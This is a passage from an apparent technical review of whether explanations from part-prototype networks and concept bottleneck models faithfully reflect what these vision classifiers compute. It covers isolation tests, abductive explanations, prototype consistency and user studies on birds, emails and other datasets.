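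When Tomczyk and colleagues removed all but one part, the evidence credited to that part didn't change at all. They also compared each part's reported contribution with the effect of removing that part from the photograph. The rank correlation was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer and at most 0.34 for the other models. This is stronger evidence of faithfulness than the exact sum, because any linear last layer gives an exact sum.

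The guarantee covers the features inside a region but not how the model determines the region's outline. The model finds the parts using features of the whole object, and wₖ depends on the size of the other parts. A change to the head could therefore affect the wing's term by moving the boundary between parts or changing the bird's total area. The effect is probably small, because when Tomczyk and colleagues replaced one part with the same part from another species, the other parts' terms changed by at most 0.044.

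### Is isolation a fair test?

The existing models were trained only on complete photographs. Given an isolated region, they might lose accuracy because the evidence outside it is missing or because the transformer handles a short list of patches badly. The drop in the second column of the accuracy table combines both effects.

Retraining helps to separate them. PDiscoFormer regained about 29 of the 33 points it had lost, so its parts contain nearly all the information needed to identify the species. ProtoPFormer regained only 7 of 48 points. But retraining isn't a clean comparison either, because only the last blocks could adapt and Tomczyk and colleagues kept the better of two training procedures. On a dataset of aircraft, PDiscoFormer's accuracy rose from 50.6% to 84.7% after retraining in isolation, far above its original accuracy, so the gain must come at least partly from better training.

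ProtoViT's fall to 0.7% also depends on the choice of regions. Its prototypes match small groups of patches, which may contain too little for a transformer to process on their own. When ProtoViT was tested with IsoPartFormer's larger parts as the regions, its accuracy in isolation was 44.8%. That is still far below 82.5%, but the 0.7% result does not show that nearly all of ProtoViT's evidence came from outside its highlighted patches.

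There is good evidence that isolating parts doesn't always damage a transformer's features. In an early version of IsoPartFormer with an unchanged pretrained backbone, isolation lowered accuracy only from 89.9% to 89.2%. The correlation between reported contributions and the effect of removing parts rose from 0.53 to 0.85. But that backbone is much larger than the ones in ProtoPNet, ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT, and may be less affected by missing patches.

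In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) avoided part of the problem by training separate classifiers for each condition. They used features from one part of a bird to predict the attributes of every part, once with normal attention and once with attention blocked between parts. They measured how much better a part's attributes were predicted from its own features than from those of other parts, in mean average precision (maximum 1). With the DINOv3 backbone, the advantage was 0.019 with normal attention and 0.070 with blocked attention. On photographs of faces, it was 0.036 and 0.266.

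With normal attention, a bird's head therefore predicted wing attributes almost as well as the wing did. Blocking attention increased the correct part's advantage, whereas simply damaging all the features would more likely have reduced it. Even then, the advantage stays small for birds, probably because the colors of a bird's parts are strongly correlated.

For existing models, the most informative further test would be to swap parts between images of real birds, as Tomczyk and colleagues did with IsoPartFormer. Every region would still contain plumage, and the network would process the whole image as usual. If replacing only a wren's head with a finch's changed the wren's wing term, unfamiliar gray patches or missing inputs could not be the cause.

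## Do the few concepts or prototypes shown settle the prediction?

A ProtoPNet for CUB sums 2,000 terms to compute each logit, but its explanation typically shows about ten of them. Even if every displayed patch is accurate, the other terms may have determined the prediction.

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* illustrates this with an invented network that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins using five prototypes:

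| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, photograph 1 | Similarity, photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| Emperor logit | | | 47 | 137 |
| Royal logit | | | 115 | 115 |

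In photograph 1, the royal logit is 5 × 1 + 10 × 8 + 15 × 2 = 115 and the emperor logit is 47, so the network predicts "royal penguin". An explanation that shows the prototype with the highest similarity would show the royal's beak. In photograph 2, the same prototype has the highest similarity, again 8, but the network predicts "emperor penguin".

Ranking prototypes by their contribution to the predicted class would help with photograph 2, where the neck patch contributes 70 to the emperor logit. For photograph 1, the ranking would still show the royal's beak, and a reader couldn't tell from the beak alone whether the bird also has an emperor's features.

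### Facts that guarantee a prediction

An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about an image's features that guarantees the prediction. Every image for which the same facts hold gets the same class. The explanation is minimal if removing any one fact would break the guarantee.

The simplest kind of explanation lists prototypes in order of similarity, so every unlisted similarity must lie between 0 and the lowest listed one. To test whether the list is sufficient, one compares the predicted class with each other class in the worst case. Unlisted similarities take their highest possible value if they favor the other class and their lowest if they favor the predicted class. If the predicted class still scores higher in every comparison, the list guarantees the prediction.

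For photograph 1, listing only the royal's beak allows the other similarities to be as high as 8. In the worst case, the emperor logit is 216 and the royal logit is 120. Adding the neck patch, whose similarity is 3, limits the three remaining similarities to 3. The worst case is then 81 for emperor and 95 for royal, so two prototypes are enough to settle the prediction. Listing the neck patch helps, even though it is evidence against a royal penguin, because it limits how high the unlisted similarities can be.

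The algorithm adds prototypes in this order until the predicted class has the highest score in every worst case. Because the last layer is linear, each check is a short calculation and needs no theorem prover.

### Limits from distances

Distances in feature space can provide tighter limits. For a grid cell z and two prototypes p and q, the triangle inequality gives

|d(z, p) − d(p, q)| ≤ d(z, q) ≤ d(z, p) + d(p, q).

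A close match with one prototype can rule out a close match with another, because the distances between prototypes are fixed after training. Suppose a cell is 0.2 from a wren's head prototype, which is itself 1.0 from a finch's head prototype. The cell must be between 0.8 and 1.2 from the finch prototype, so with ε = 0.0001 in ProtoPNet's formula, its similarity to that prototype is between 0.53 and 0.94.

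Two known distances narrow the possibilities further, because the cell's vector must lie where two spheres intersect. If the prototypes are 0.5 apart and the cell is 0.3 from one and 0.4 from the other, the intersection fits inside a sphere of radius 0.24.

These facts describe single cells, but the network uses the highest similarity on the whole grid, so the explanation has to limit what many cells can contain to rule out a strong match. The algorithm adds pairs of cells and prototypes, closest first, until the guarantee holds. It then removes unnecessary pairs until the guarantee needs all that remain. The result is minimal in that sense, but a different set of pairs might be smaller.

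### How long the explanations are

The paper tests this on ProtoPNets for seven datasets, starting training with ten prototypes per class. The table shows the average number of items needed to settle the prediction. The lists of pairs use the triangle inequality and, except on CIFAR-10, come from a sample of five images per class.

| Dataset | Prototypes at start | Prototypes listed, correct predictions | Prototypes listed, incorrect | Pairs listed, correct | Pairs listed, incorrect |
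|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 9 | – | 6 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 37 | 62 | 7 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 868 | 941 | 277 | 394 |
| Flowers | 1,020 | 194 | 526 | 395 | 974 |
| Pets | 370 | 68 | 123 | 749 | 18,130 |
| Cars | 1,960 | 12 | 141 | 992 | 31,634 |
| CUB | 2,000 | 217 | 352 | 671 | 98,000 |

On CUB and Pets, explaining incorrect predictions required every possible pair. The paper suggests that the size of an explanation could indicate uncertainty. Incorrect predictions probably need longer explanations because the predicted class tends to have only a small lead, which even slightly loose limits can overturn.

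The average number of prototypes needed for a correct prediction was usually above ten, and the paper concludes from this that nearly all of these models' usual explanations are misleading. But an average above ten doesn't show that nearly all predictions needed more than ten. On Cars, the average was 12, so many correct predictions may have needed ten or fewer. The evidence is stronger on CUB, where the average was 217.

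The guarantee also has to hold for a worst case that can combine similarities no photograph would produce together, such as strong matches to the heads of many unrelated species. A shorter list might therefore be enough for every real photograph of a bird, but this method couldn't prove it.

### Which prototype networks need fewer

In August 2026, Soria and colleagues extended the method to networks that use other similarity measures. The table shows the average number of prototypes needed to settle the prediction. For PIP-Net, it gives the lower of the averages from two methods. In the Gaussian network, each prototype has a width as well as a position.

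| Network | CUB | Pets | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 314 | 99 | 199 |
| Gaussian | 95 | 63 | 257 |
| ProtoPool | 67 | – | – |
| TesNet | 58 | 16 | 295 |
| PIP-Net | 18 | 30 | 103 |

Soria and colleagues attribute PIP-Net's short explanations to its last layer, in which most weights are zero and none are negative. The prototypes with nonzero weights for the predicted class determine that class's logit exactly. PIP-Net's similarity scores also can't exceed 1, which limits how high the other classes' logits can be.

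The networks differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the last layer. Training also affects how many prototypes a prediction needs. The ProtoPNet in the earlier paper was about as accurate on CUB as the one here but needed 239 prototypes on average instead of 314. The number varies even more between photographs. PIP-Net needs 18 on average on CUB, but the standard deviation is 38, so some predictions need far more.

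### How much of a logit five concepts carry

CBMs have the same problem when their last layer uses many concepts. Srivastava and colleagues compared several models' explanations of one bird photograph. They also retrained the last layers, limiting them to an average of five nonzero weights per class. The shares are calculated from the contributions they report.

| Model | Five largest contributions | Sum of all others | Share carried by the five |
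|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 0.02 each | 41.25 | 0.2% |
| Label-free CBM | 1.01 to 1.77 | 4.22 | 63% |
| LaBo, limited | 0.11 to 3.98 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Label-free CBM, limited | 0.25 to 2.39 | 0.00 | 100% |

The concepts displayed for LaBo's original model account for almost none of the logit. In two other examples, the top five concepts in the original Label-free CBM account for 50% and 58% of the logit.

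A share isn't always meaningful, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. For the same photograph, the four largest contributions in Yan and colleagues' method ranged from 89 to 101, but the concepts outside its top five totaled −171.50. Someone who saw only the top of the list would greatly overestimate the evidence for the predicted species.

Srivastava and colleagues also measured how often predictions on CUB changed when they kept only the five largest weights for each class. With Label-free CBM, 49% of predictions changed, compared with 81% for LaBo, 98% for the method of Yan and colleagues, and 0.12% for VLG-CBM, which Srivastava and colleagues developed. The last figure is low because VLG-CBM had already been limited to an average of five weights per class. The test also removes weights from every class at once, so it measures whether a smaller model would agree with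 the original, not whether the five concepts displayed for one photograph guarantee its prediction.

Concepts that account for 100% of a class's logit may still not settle the prediction, because it also depends on the other classes' logits. Five concepts may fully determine the wren logit, for example, while the finch logit can depend on five others that the display leaves out. In an example from De Santis and colleagues, a Discover-then-Name model classified a skin lesion as melanoma with 17% confidence, barely more than the 14% expected from guessing among seven classes. Two concepts, "magnesium" (+0.05) and "ted" (+0.03), made up essentially all of the concept contributions to the melanoma logit. With contributions this small, the outcome must have depended mainly on the other classes' logits or on the constants that the last layer adds for each class.

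### Absent concepts and negative weights

A concept can support a class by being absent. In Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM, a score below the training average is negative, and multiplying it by a negative weight gives a positive contribution. For example, a score of −1.2 and a weight of −1.5 contribute +1.80. Oikarinen and colleagues display this kind of contribution as "NOT" followed by the concept's name. On CUB, such contributions made up 23.1% of the top-five entries for Label-free CBM and 0.56% for VLG-CBM.

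VLG-CBM's low figure depends partly on how it labels concepts. The version that De Santis and colleagues trained on labels for every concept in every photograph correctly identified a great grey shrike, but its top four concepts were all absent ones:

- NOT red shoulders (+1.80)
- NOT stocky body (+1.35)
- NOT large black spider (+0.88)
- NOT small blue green body (+0.77)

These four accounted for 77% of the logit. The absence of a feature can be good evidence, since a bird without red shoulders is unlikely to be a red-winged blackbird. But the list also fits many other species, so it explains little about why the model predicted a shrike. In the model that De Santis and colleagues built from discovered concepts, "black mask across eyes" contributed most to the prediction (+4.64).

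A display that shows only the largest positive contributions leaves out negative ones, which are evidence against the predicted class. Schrodi and colleagues instead rank concepts by the absolute size of their contributions, so strong opposing evidence can appear. Even then, many small negative contributions can add up without any of them ranking high enough to be shown.

### Short guarantees that cover fewer cases

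A guarantee can require far fewer concepts if it covers fewer alternatives. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest sets of named concepts that preserve an ordinary classifier's prediction when other concepts are erased from the image's feature vector. In their examples, "harbour" alone was enough to preserve the prediction "ship", and "forest" alone was enough to preserve "deer".

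In the penguin example, the royal's beak alone is sufficient in this sense for photograph 1. The other prototypes have similarities of 1, 3, 1 and 2, and erasing any of them sets its similarity to 0. So whichever are erased, the emperor logit can't exceed 47 and the royal logit is at least 80. The explanation fails for photograph 2 because the emperor's features are stronger there, and erasing features from photograph 1 doesn't test that case.

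Testing every combination of erased concepts would take too long, so Canizales and colleagues assume that if the prediction still matches the original after some concepts are erased, restoring any of them won't change it. They then need to test only the case where every unlisted concept is erased. They report evidence that supports this assumption for their models, but the assumption doesn't hold in general. If we keep only the royal's crests in photograph 1, the logits are 30 for royal and 0 for emperor, so the crests pass the test. Restoring the emperor's beak and neck patch raises the emperor logit to 40 and changes the prediction to emperor.

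One image can also have very many minimal explanations. For satellite photographs of lakes that a model mistook for pasture, one search found an average of more than 10,000 per image. Each is sufficient under the method's assumptions, so sufficiency alone doesn't determine which one to show. Canizales and colleagues favor those that recur across many images with the same outcome.

### Naming only the main contributors

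A list of 217 prototypes far exceeds the limit of 32 concepts that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend for readers. One reply is that an explanation only has to include the main contributors to the prediction, even if they don't guarantee it. De Santis and colleagues take roughly this view when they count how many concepts cover 95% of the absolute contributions. In a photograph of a bridegroom, their model's top five concepts supplied 9.48 of the 9.74 points that all concepts contributed.

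This is a reasonable standard, as long as readers don't mistake a list of the main contributors for a sufficient explanation. Concepts that account for 95% of a logit can still leave out what decided a close case. If the wren logit is 10.0, with 0.5 of it from unlisted concepts, and the finch logit is 9.8, then removing the unlisted concepts' contribution would lower the wren logit to 9.5, below the finch's.

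A more useful display would show contributions to the predicted class's lead over its closest rival, along with the sum of the contributions it omits. For the penguins, each prototype's contribution to royal's lead over emperor is its similarity times the difference between its weights for the two classes. In photograph 1, the royal's beak contributes +80 and everything else −12, so royal leads by 68. In photograph 2, the beak again contributes +80, but everything else contributes −102, so emperor leads by 22. The sum of the omitted contributions is enough to distinguish the two cases, although it doesn't identify the features that made the difference.

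Some models avoid the problem by using only the items they show. ProtoTree does this when it follows a single path. Stammer and colleagues' classifier does it when it stops early, because the concepts it hasn't reached don't affect the prediction.

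## Do people see in the explanation what the model computed?

An explanation can list every item a model used and still mislead readers who take the items to mean something else. When a prototype network shows two matched patches side by side, people will assume that the network detected the likeness they see.

### Similar vectors and similar pictures

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) used ProtoPNets trained on the CUB bird photographs to test whether patches with similar vectors look alike to people, and whether patches that look alike have similar vectors. They found failures in both directions.

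In the first experiment, they took a photograph that the network classified correctly and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. They then searched for faint noise that would move the match elsewhere, by maximizing

average similarity in the new place − average similarity in the old place.

No pixel value could change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for people to notice. In one example, after the change, the head prototype matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head, but the network still predicted the right species.

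To measure how often this works, they tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes in 200 photographs. At least one of the five moved in 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and in 93.0% with a ResNet-34. Training on deliberately altered images lowered these figures to 34.0% and 27.0%, but also lowered species accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

Such noise has to be made deliberately, but the second experiment is closer to what could happen in practice, when training photographs come from several sources. Hoffmann and colleagues strongly compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species as JPEG files and left those of the other 100 unchanged. Compression leaves traces that people barely notice. In their examples, when they replaced a compressed test photograph with its original, the similarity to the prototype that had matched best dropped sharply,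 and different prototypes now matched best.

Accuracy was 80% to 82% when the test photographs had the same compression as in training, and 45% to 50% on the original photographs. The two test sets differ only in the 100 species whose photographs were compressed, so the entire drop comes from those species. If accuracy was initially about the same for those species as for the other half, it must have fallen to between 9% and 18% for them.

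The network had evidently learned to use compression as evidence of the species. The patches in its explanations had the same compression traces, so in a sense the explanations showed this evidence, but someone comparing two pictures of heads would not have noticed it. Compressing a random half of the training photographs mostly solved the problem. Accuracy on the two test sets then differed by less than 2 points, although removing the compression still changed some similarities.

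### Does a prototype stay on the same part?

People who see a prototype of a wren's head will expect it to match heads in other photographs. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, proposed two scores to test this on CUB. For each test photograph of the prototype's species, they draw a 72-by-72-pixel box around the point of highest similarity to the prototype and note which of the 15 labeled body parts lie inside.

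The consistency score is the percentage of prototypes for which the box contains the same body part in at least 80% of the photographs. For example, a prototype is consistent if its box contains the beak in 27 of 30 wren photographs (90%). The stability score is the percentage of photographs in which the box contains exactly the same parts after random noise is added to the image, averaged over prototypes.

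| Network (ResNet-34) | Consistency | Stability | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0% | 21.6% | 70.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1% | 53.8% | 79.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4% | 57.6% | 80.3% |
| TesNet | 53.3% | 65.4% | 82.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 70.6% | 72.1% | 84.0% |

With five different backbones, at most 31.6% of ProtoPNet's prototypes were consistent. One inconsistent prototype for the yellow-billed cuckoo matched the wing in some photographs and the belly or feet in others. A reader who saw only the prototype's training patch could not know this.

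Much of the new network's improvement comes from changing the last layer so that a species' prototypes affect only that species' logit. This change alone raised consistency from 52.9% to 67.5%. It also raised the average number of closely similar prototypes from other species from 3.9 to 8.5. This supports the earlier concern that penalizing matches with other species pushes apart the vectors of similar-looking patches.

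Both scores depend on where the enlarged similarity grid peaks. Such highlights are often misplaced, so a low score may partly reflect an inaccurate map. A high score is also limited evidence, because the box covers a tenth of the image and can contain the beak, crown and throat at once. Later work still uses the scores. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024), for example, tests four backbones and reports higher consistency than earlier networks.

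### Can people judge the matches?

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies, with 50 crowd workers each, that tested ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two methods that explain a prediction with a heat map. The studies hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With ProtoPNet's explanations, they accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree's, they accepted 66.0% and 62.8%, so the explanations barely helped them notice mistakes. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. But nobody judged the predictions without an explanation, so we can't tell whether the explanations made people trust the model more.

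In the second task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and chose the one they thought was correct. On photographs that the model had classified correctly, they were right 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. With GradCAM heat maps, they were right 71.2% of the time. When the model was wrong, participants using GradCAM found the correct species only 26.4% of the time. The study did not test the prototype networks on misclassified photographs.

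Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, their ratings had almost no correlation with the model's similarities (0.06). The result for ProtoPNet is much less clear, because the study could easily have missed a real relationship. The rank correlations in the two tasks were −0.25 (p = 0.49) and −0.52 (p = 0.12), where a negative value apparently means agreement. Neither was statistically significant, but correlations of this size would give these p-values with only ten data points, presumably one for each rank in the list of ten prototypes.

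*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale. It also objects that HIVE hid the similarity values and sorted the prototypes by class, although many part-prototype networks don't reach a prediction that way. Participants might have done better if they had seen the similarity values. But a ProtoPNet's full explanation includes ten prototypes with their source images, heat maps, similarities and weights, and Kim and colleagues had simplified it in response to pilot studies.

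People can miss a wrong prediction even when the explanation is faithful. If a network confuses two sparrows because their heads are nearly identical, a faithful explanation will show two nearly identical heads, and most people will find it convincing. The mismatch between people's similarity ratings and the network's is more direct evidence that they judge patches differently. Elhadri and colleagues still list this gap as unresolved in their review of work up to 2025.

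Participants still valued the explanations. Before switching to a model without explanations, they wanted it to be 6.2 points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses.

### Splitting a prototype that mixes two things

One remedy is to let users repair prototypes that don't make sense to them. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) introduces YoursProtoP, which splits a PIP-Net prototype in two when the prototype responds to, for example, both heads and wings.

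The method first looks for prototypes whose best-matching patches form at least two separate groups in feature space. A user then labels the patches of such a prototype as "concept A", "concept B" or "something else". The method copies the prototype and trains only the original and the copy, using the loss −log(activation) to make the original respond to A and the copy to B. PIP-Net's prototypes compete for each patch, so raising one activation lowers the other. Patches that belong to other prototypes are used as a reference, and both the original and the copy should have low activations on them.

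In a study with 54 participants, each person reviewed ten prototypes that the search had picked as the most mixed.

| Images | Prototypes judged inconsistent | Split prototypes judged more consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.7% | 88.3% |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% |
| Pets | 70.6% | 80.4% |

The work took each participant 6 to 10 minutes. Participants largely agreed on how to sort the patches of birds and cars, but agreement was only 50% for pets, possibly because some of those prototypes mixed more than two things. On CUB, splitting ten prototypes automatically left accuracy at 84.3% and raised purity, the share of a prototype's patches that show the same body part, from 0.84 to 0.90. On a synthetic dataset, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew.

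Purity and the consistency score can rank models differently. ProtoPool has lower purity than ProtoPNet (0.35 compared with 0.44) but higher consistency. This may be because the consistency score is calculated from photographs of a single species, while the patches used for purity can come from many species.

Participants judged whether the new groups of patches looked coherent, which is a reasonable test of whether a prototype now stands for one thing. They didn't have to say what the network detected in those patches, so a prototype whose patches all show red wings could still stand for red, for wings or for both.

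### Inspecting what a concept has learned

Users of a CBM see a concept's name, such as "striped chest", and a score, but no examples of what the model counts as a striped chest. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) adds prototypes that show such examples. A segmentation network first cuts the image into parts and blacks out everything else around each one. The model then compares each part with the prototypes, each of which has a picture and a list of concepts. The part gets its concepts from the prototypes it matches, and a final network predicts the class from the resulting yes-or-no values.

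A table can show every prototype's picture next to its concepts. If only two prototypes are listed as "digit is 3", part of an image counts as a 3 only if it matches one of the two pictures. To prevent a prototype from holding information that isn't in its picture, the model computes the prototype's vector from the picture. Halfway through training, it also replaces each picture with the nearest part of a real training image.

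Users can correct the table, which an ordinary CBM doesn't have. Colamonaco and colleagues trained a model on images of two handwritten digits with some wrong concept labels, and some prototypes ended up with the wrong digit in their list. Removing these prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labeled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%. Correcting their lists instead raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

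Colamonaco and colleagues' model was slightly less accurate than an ordinary concept bottleneck model (CBM) on photographs of celebrities, with a concept accuracy of 78.5% compared with 81.3%. The two were practically equal on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, but there Colamonaco and colleagues used the whole photograph as a single part. A user can therefore confirm that the bird has striped wings but can't tell whether the model matched the wings or recognized the species.

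The table also doesn't define what counts as a match. A neural network still turns the picture and the new image part into vectors and compares them. In principle, the network could therefore match two parts that people would consider different, as in the failures that Hoffmann and colleagues found.

### Do concepts help people make decisions?

Named concepts avoid the problem of judging visual likeness, since people can check for themselves whether a chest has stripes. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested whether such concepts help people classify things. They analyzed data from 705 participants in two tasks. One was to decide whether an email was legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". The other was to tell Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows, using concepts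 such as "striped chest" and "white throat".

Each model used six concepts. Participants classified ten items, eight of which the model got right, and received one of four levels of support. The table shows how often participants were correct.

| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

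For emails, every kind of support helped, but adding concepts to the label made no significant difference overall. Concepts did help when the model was wrong. On those emails, participants who saw only the label were right 55% of the time, while those who also saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time.

For birds, the two groups with concepts did significantly better than people without support, while the label-only group did not. But neither group with concepts was significantly better than the label-only group, so the full sample doesn't show that concepts add anything to a label.

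The clearest benefit appeared among people who changed concepts. In the bird task, participants changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones, so they mostly used the feature as intended. They were correct on 88% of the birds for which they changed something and 79% of the others. In the email task, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones, but the changes made no difference to accuracy. Bogani and colleagues think concepts work best when the task feels difficult and the concepts are easy to recognize. It is easier to tell whether a bird has a striped chest than whether an email has an "operational tone".

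About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did so. Excluding them raised that group's accuracy for birds to 86%, a barely significant improvement over the label-only group (p = 0.049). This may be because the people who chose to interact were more motivated. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference for emails, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

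The bird task was also favorable to the model. Bogani and colleagues selected 20 photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible and checked the labels by hand. Corrections would probably help less if the wings were hidden, if the labels came from the species rather than the photograph, or if there were 112 concepts instead of six.

### What wrong concepts do to trust

Overall trust ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups with support, but participants who had changed concepts agreed less than the label-only group that the system could outperform a novice. Looking closely at the concepts may have made the system's mistakes more obvious.

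Bogani and colleagues also examined birds the model had classified correctly despite one or two wrong concepts. When participants couldn't change the concepts, each additional error multiplied the odds that they would accept the correct prediction by 0.72. If 90% accepted it with no errors, about 87% would accept it with one error and 82% with two.

Errors had no such effect when participants could change the concepts, and the difference between the two groups was significant (p = 0.042). The analysis was exploratory, and the figure of 0.72 is uncertain enough to be compatible with no effect. Still, it makes sense that people distrust a prediction when they can see that the stated reason is false, and that being able to fix the reason restores some of that trust.

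### Explanations rated by other models

In *CBX-Bench*, Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) proposed using multimodal models to rate CBM explanations because user studies are slow. They first collected human preferences between explanations for photographs of birds, objects and scenes. In each of 900 comparisons, three people, mostly students, saw a photograph, its true class, and the prediction and top five concepts from each of two CBMs, then chose the better explanation or called it a tie. All three agreed in only 31.4% of comparisons.

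Five small multimodal models then rated each explanation from 1 to 9, and Karadag and colleagues added up the ratings. Where people had a clear preference, the totals ranked the two explanations in the same order as people did about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to 83% on comparisons where all three people agreed. Asking the models to compare two explanations directly worked less well, because swapping the order changed between 17% and 33% of their answers.

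The ratings measure something other than accuracy. On CUB, a model that derives its concepts from image captions got the highest rating, 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a species accuracy of 76.9%. V2C-CBM got the lowest rating, 0.31, with an accuracy of 83.0%.

The ratings measure plausibility, because nothing the raters receive would let them check what the CBM used. They see the photograph, the true and predicted classes, and five concepts with their shares of the contribution. Their instructions include a criterion called "concept faithfulness", but that criterion is whether the weights reflect "plausible discriminative importance".

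Suppose two CBMs list the same five concepts with the same shares for a photograph of a wren. One model detects the striped chest from the chest, and the other infers it from the head. The raters receive identical inputs and must give identical ratings, although only one explanation is faithful. A stronger multimodal model or a human expert would have the same problem.

CBX-Bench also hides from raters when the concepts shown account for little of the logit, because it rescales the five contributions to add up to 1. In the LaBo explanation described earlier, each of the top five concepts would get a share of 0.20, even though the five together made up almost none of the logit.

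A less faithful explanation can even get a higher rating. If a model recognizes a tern by the water behind it, an explanation that lists "water" is accurate but will probably lose points for relevance. A textbook list of the tern's field marks would get a better rating. Karadag and colleagues caution that a high rank does not prove that an explanation is fully faithful. Their benchmark is better suited to finding explanations that people would reject at first sight, such as one that lists "loud music" for a bird.

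### Useful without being faithful

An explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful. Suppose a model recognizes a Savannah sparrow from its head but reports "striped chest" because that species usually has one. A birdwatcher who reads this will look at the chest, see the stripes and accept the correct prediction with good reason. The explanation is useful because it points to a fact about the bird that the birdwatcher can check, even though the model didn't use the chest.

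Someone who thinks the model relies on the chest when it actually relies on the head may misjudge when it will fail. They might wrongly expect it to cope with a photograph in which leaves hide the head but the chest is visible. They might also try to improve the model by collecting more photographs of chests, which would not help much.

The experiment by Bogani and colleagues contains a mild case of this, because the display left out part of what determined the prediction. Participants saw only whether each concept was detected, but the last layer used graded scores. The instructions for the email task warned that the same combination of concepts could therefore lead to different predictions. People still did better with the display than without any support.

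To test whether people understand the model, a study would have to compare their answers to questions about the model with its behavior. For example, participants could read the explanation for a photograph of a sparrow and predict whether the model would change its answer if the stripes on the chest were removed. The researchers would then remove the stripes from the photograph and run the model again.
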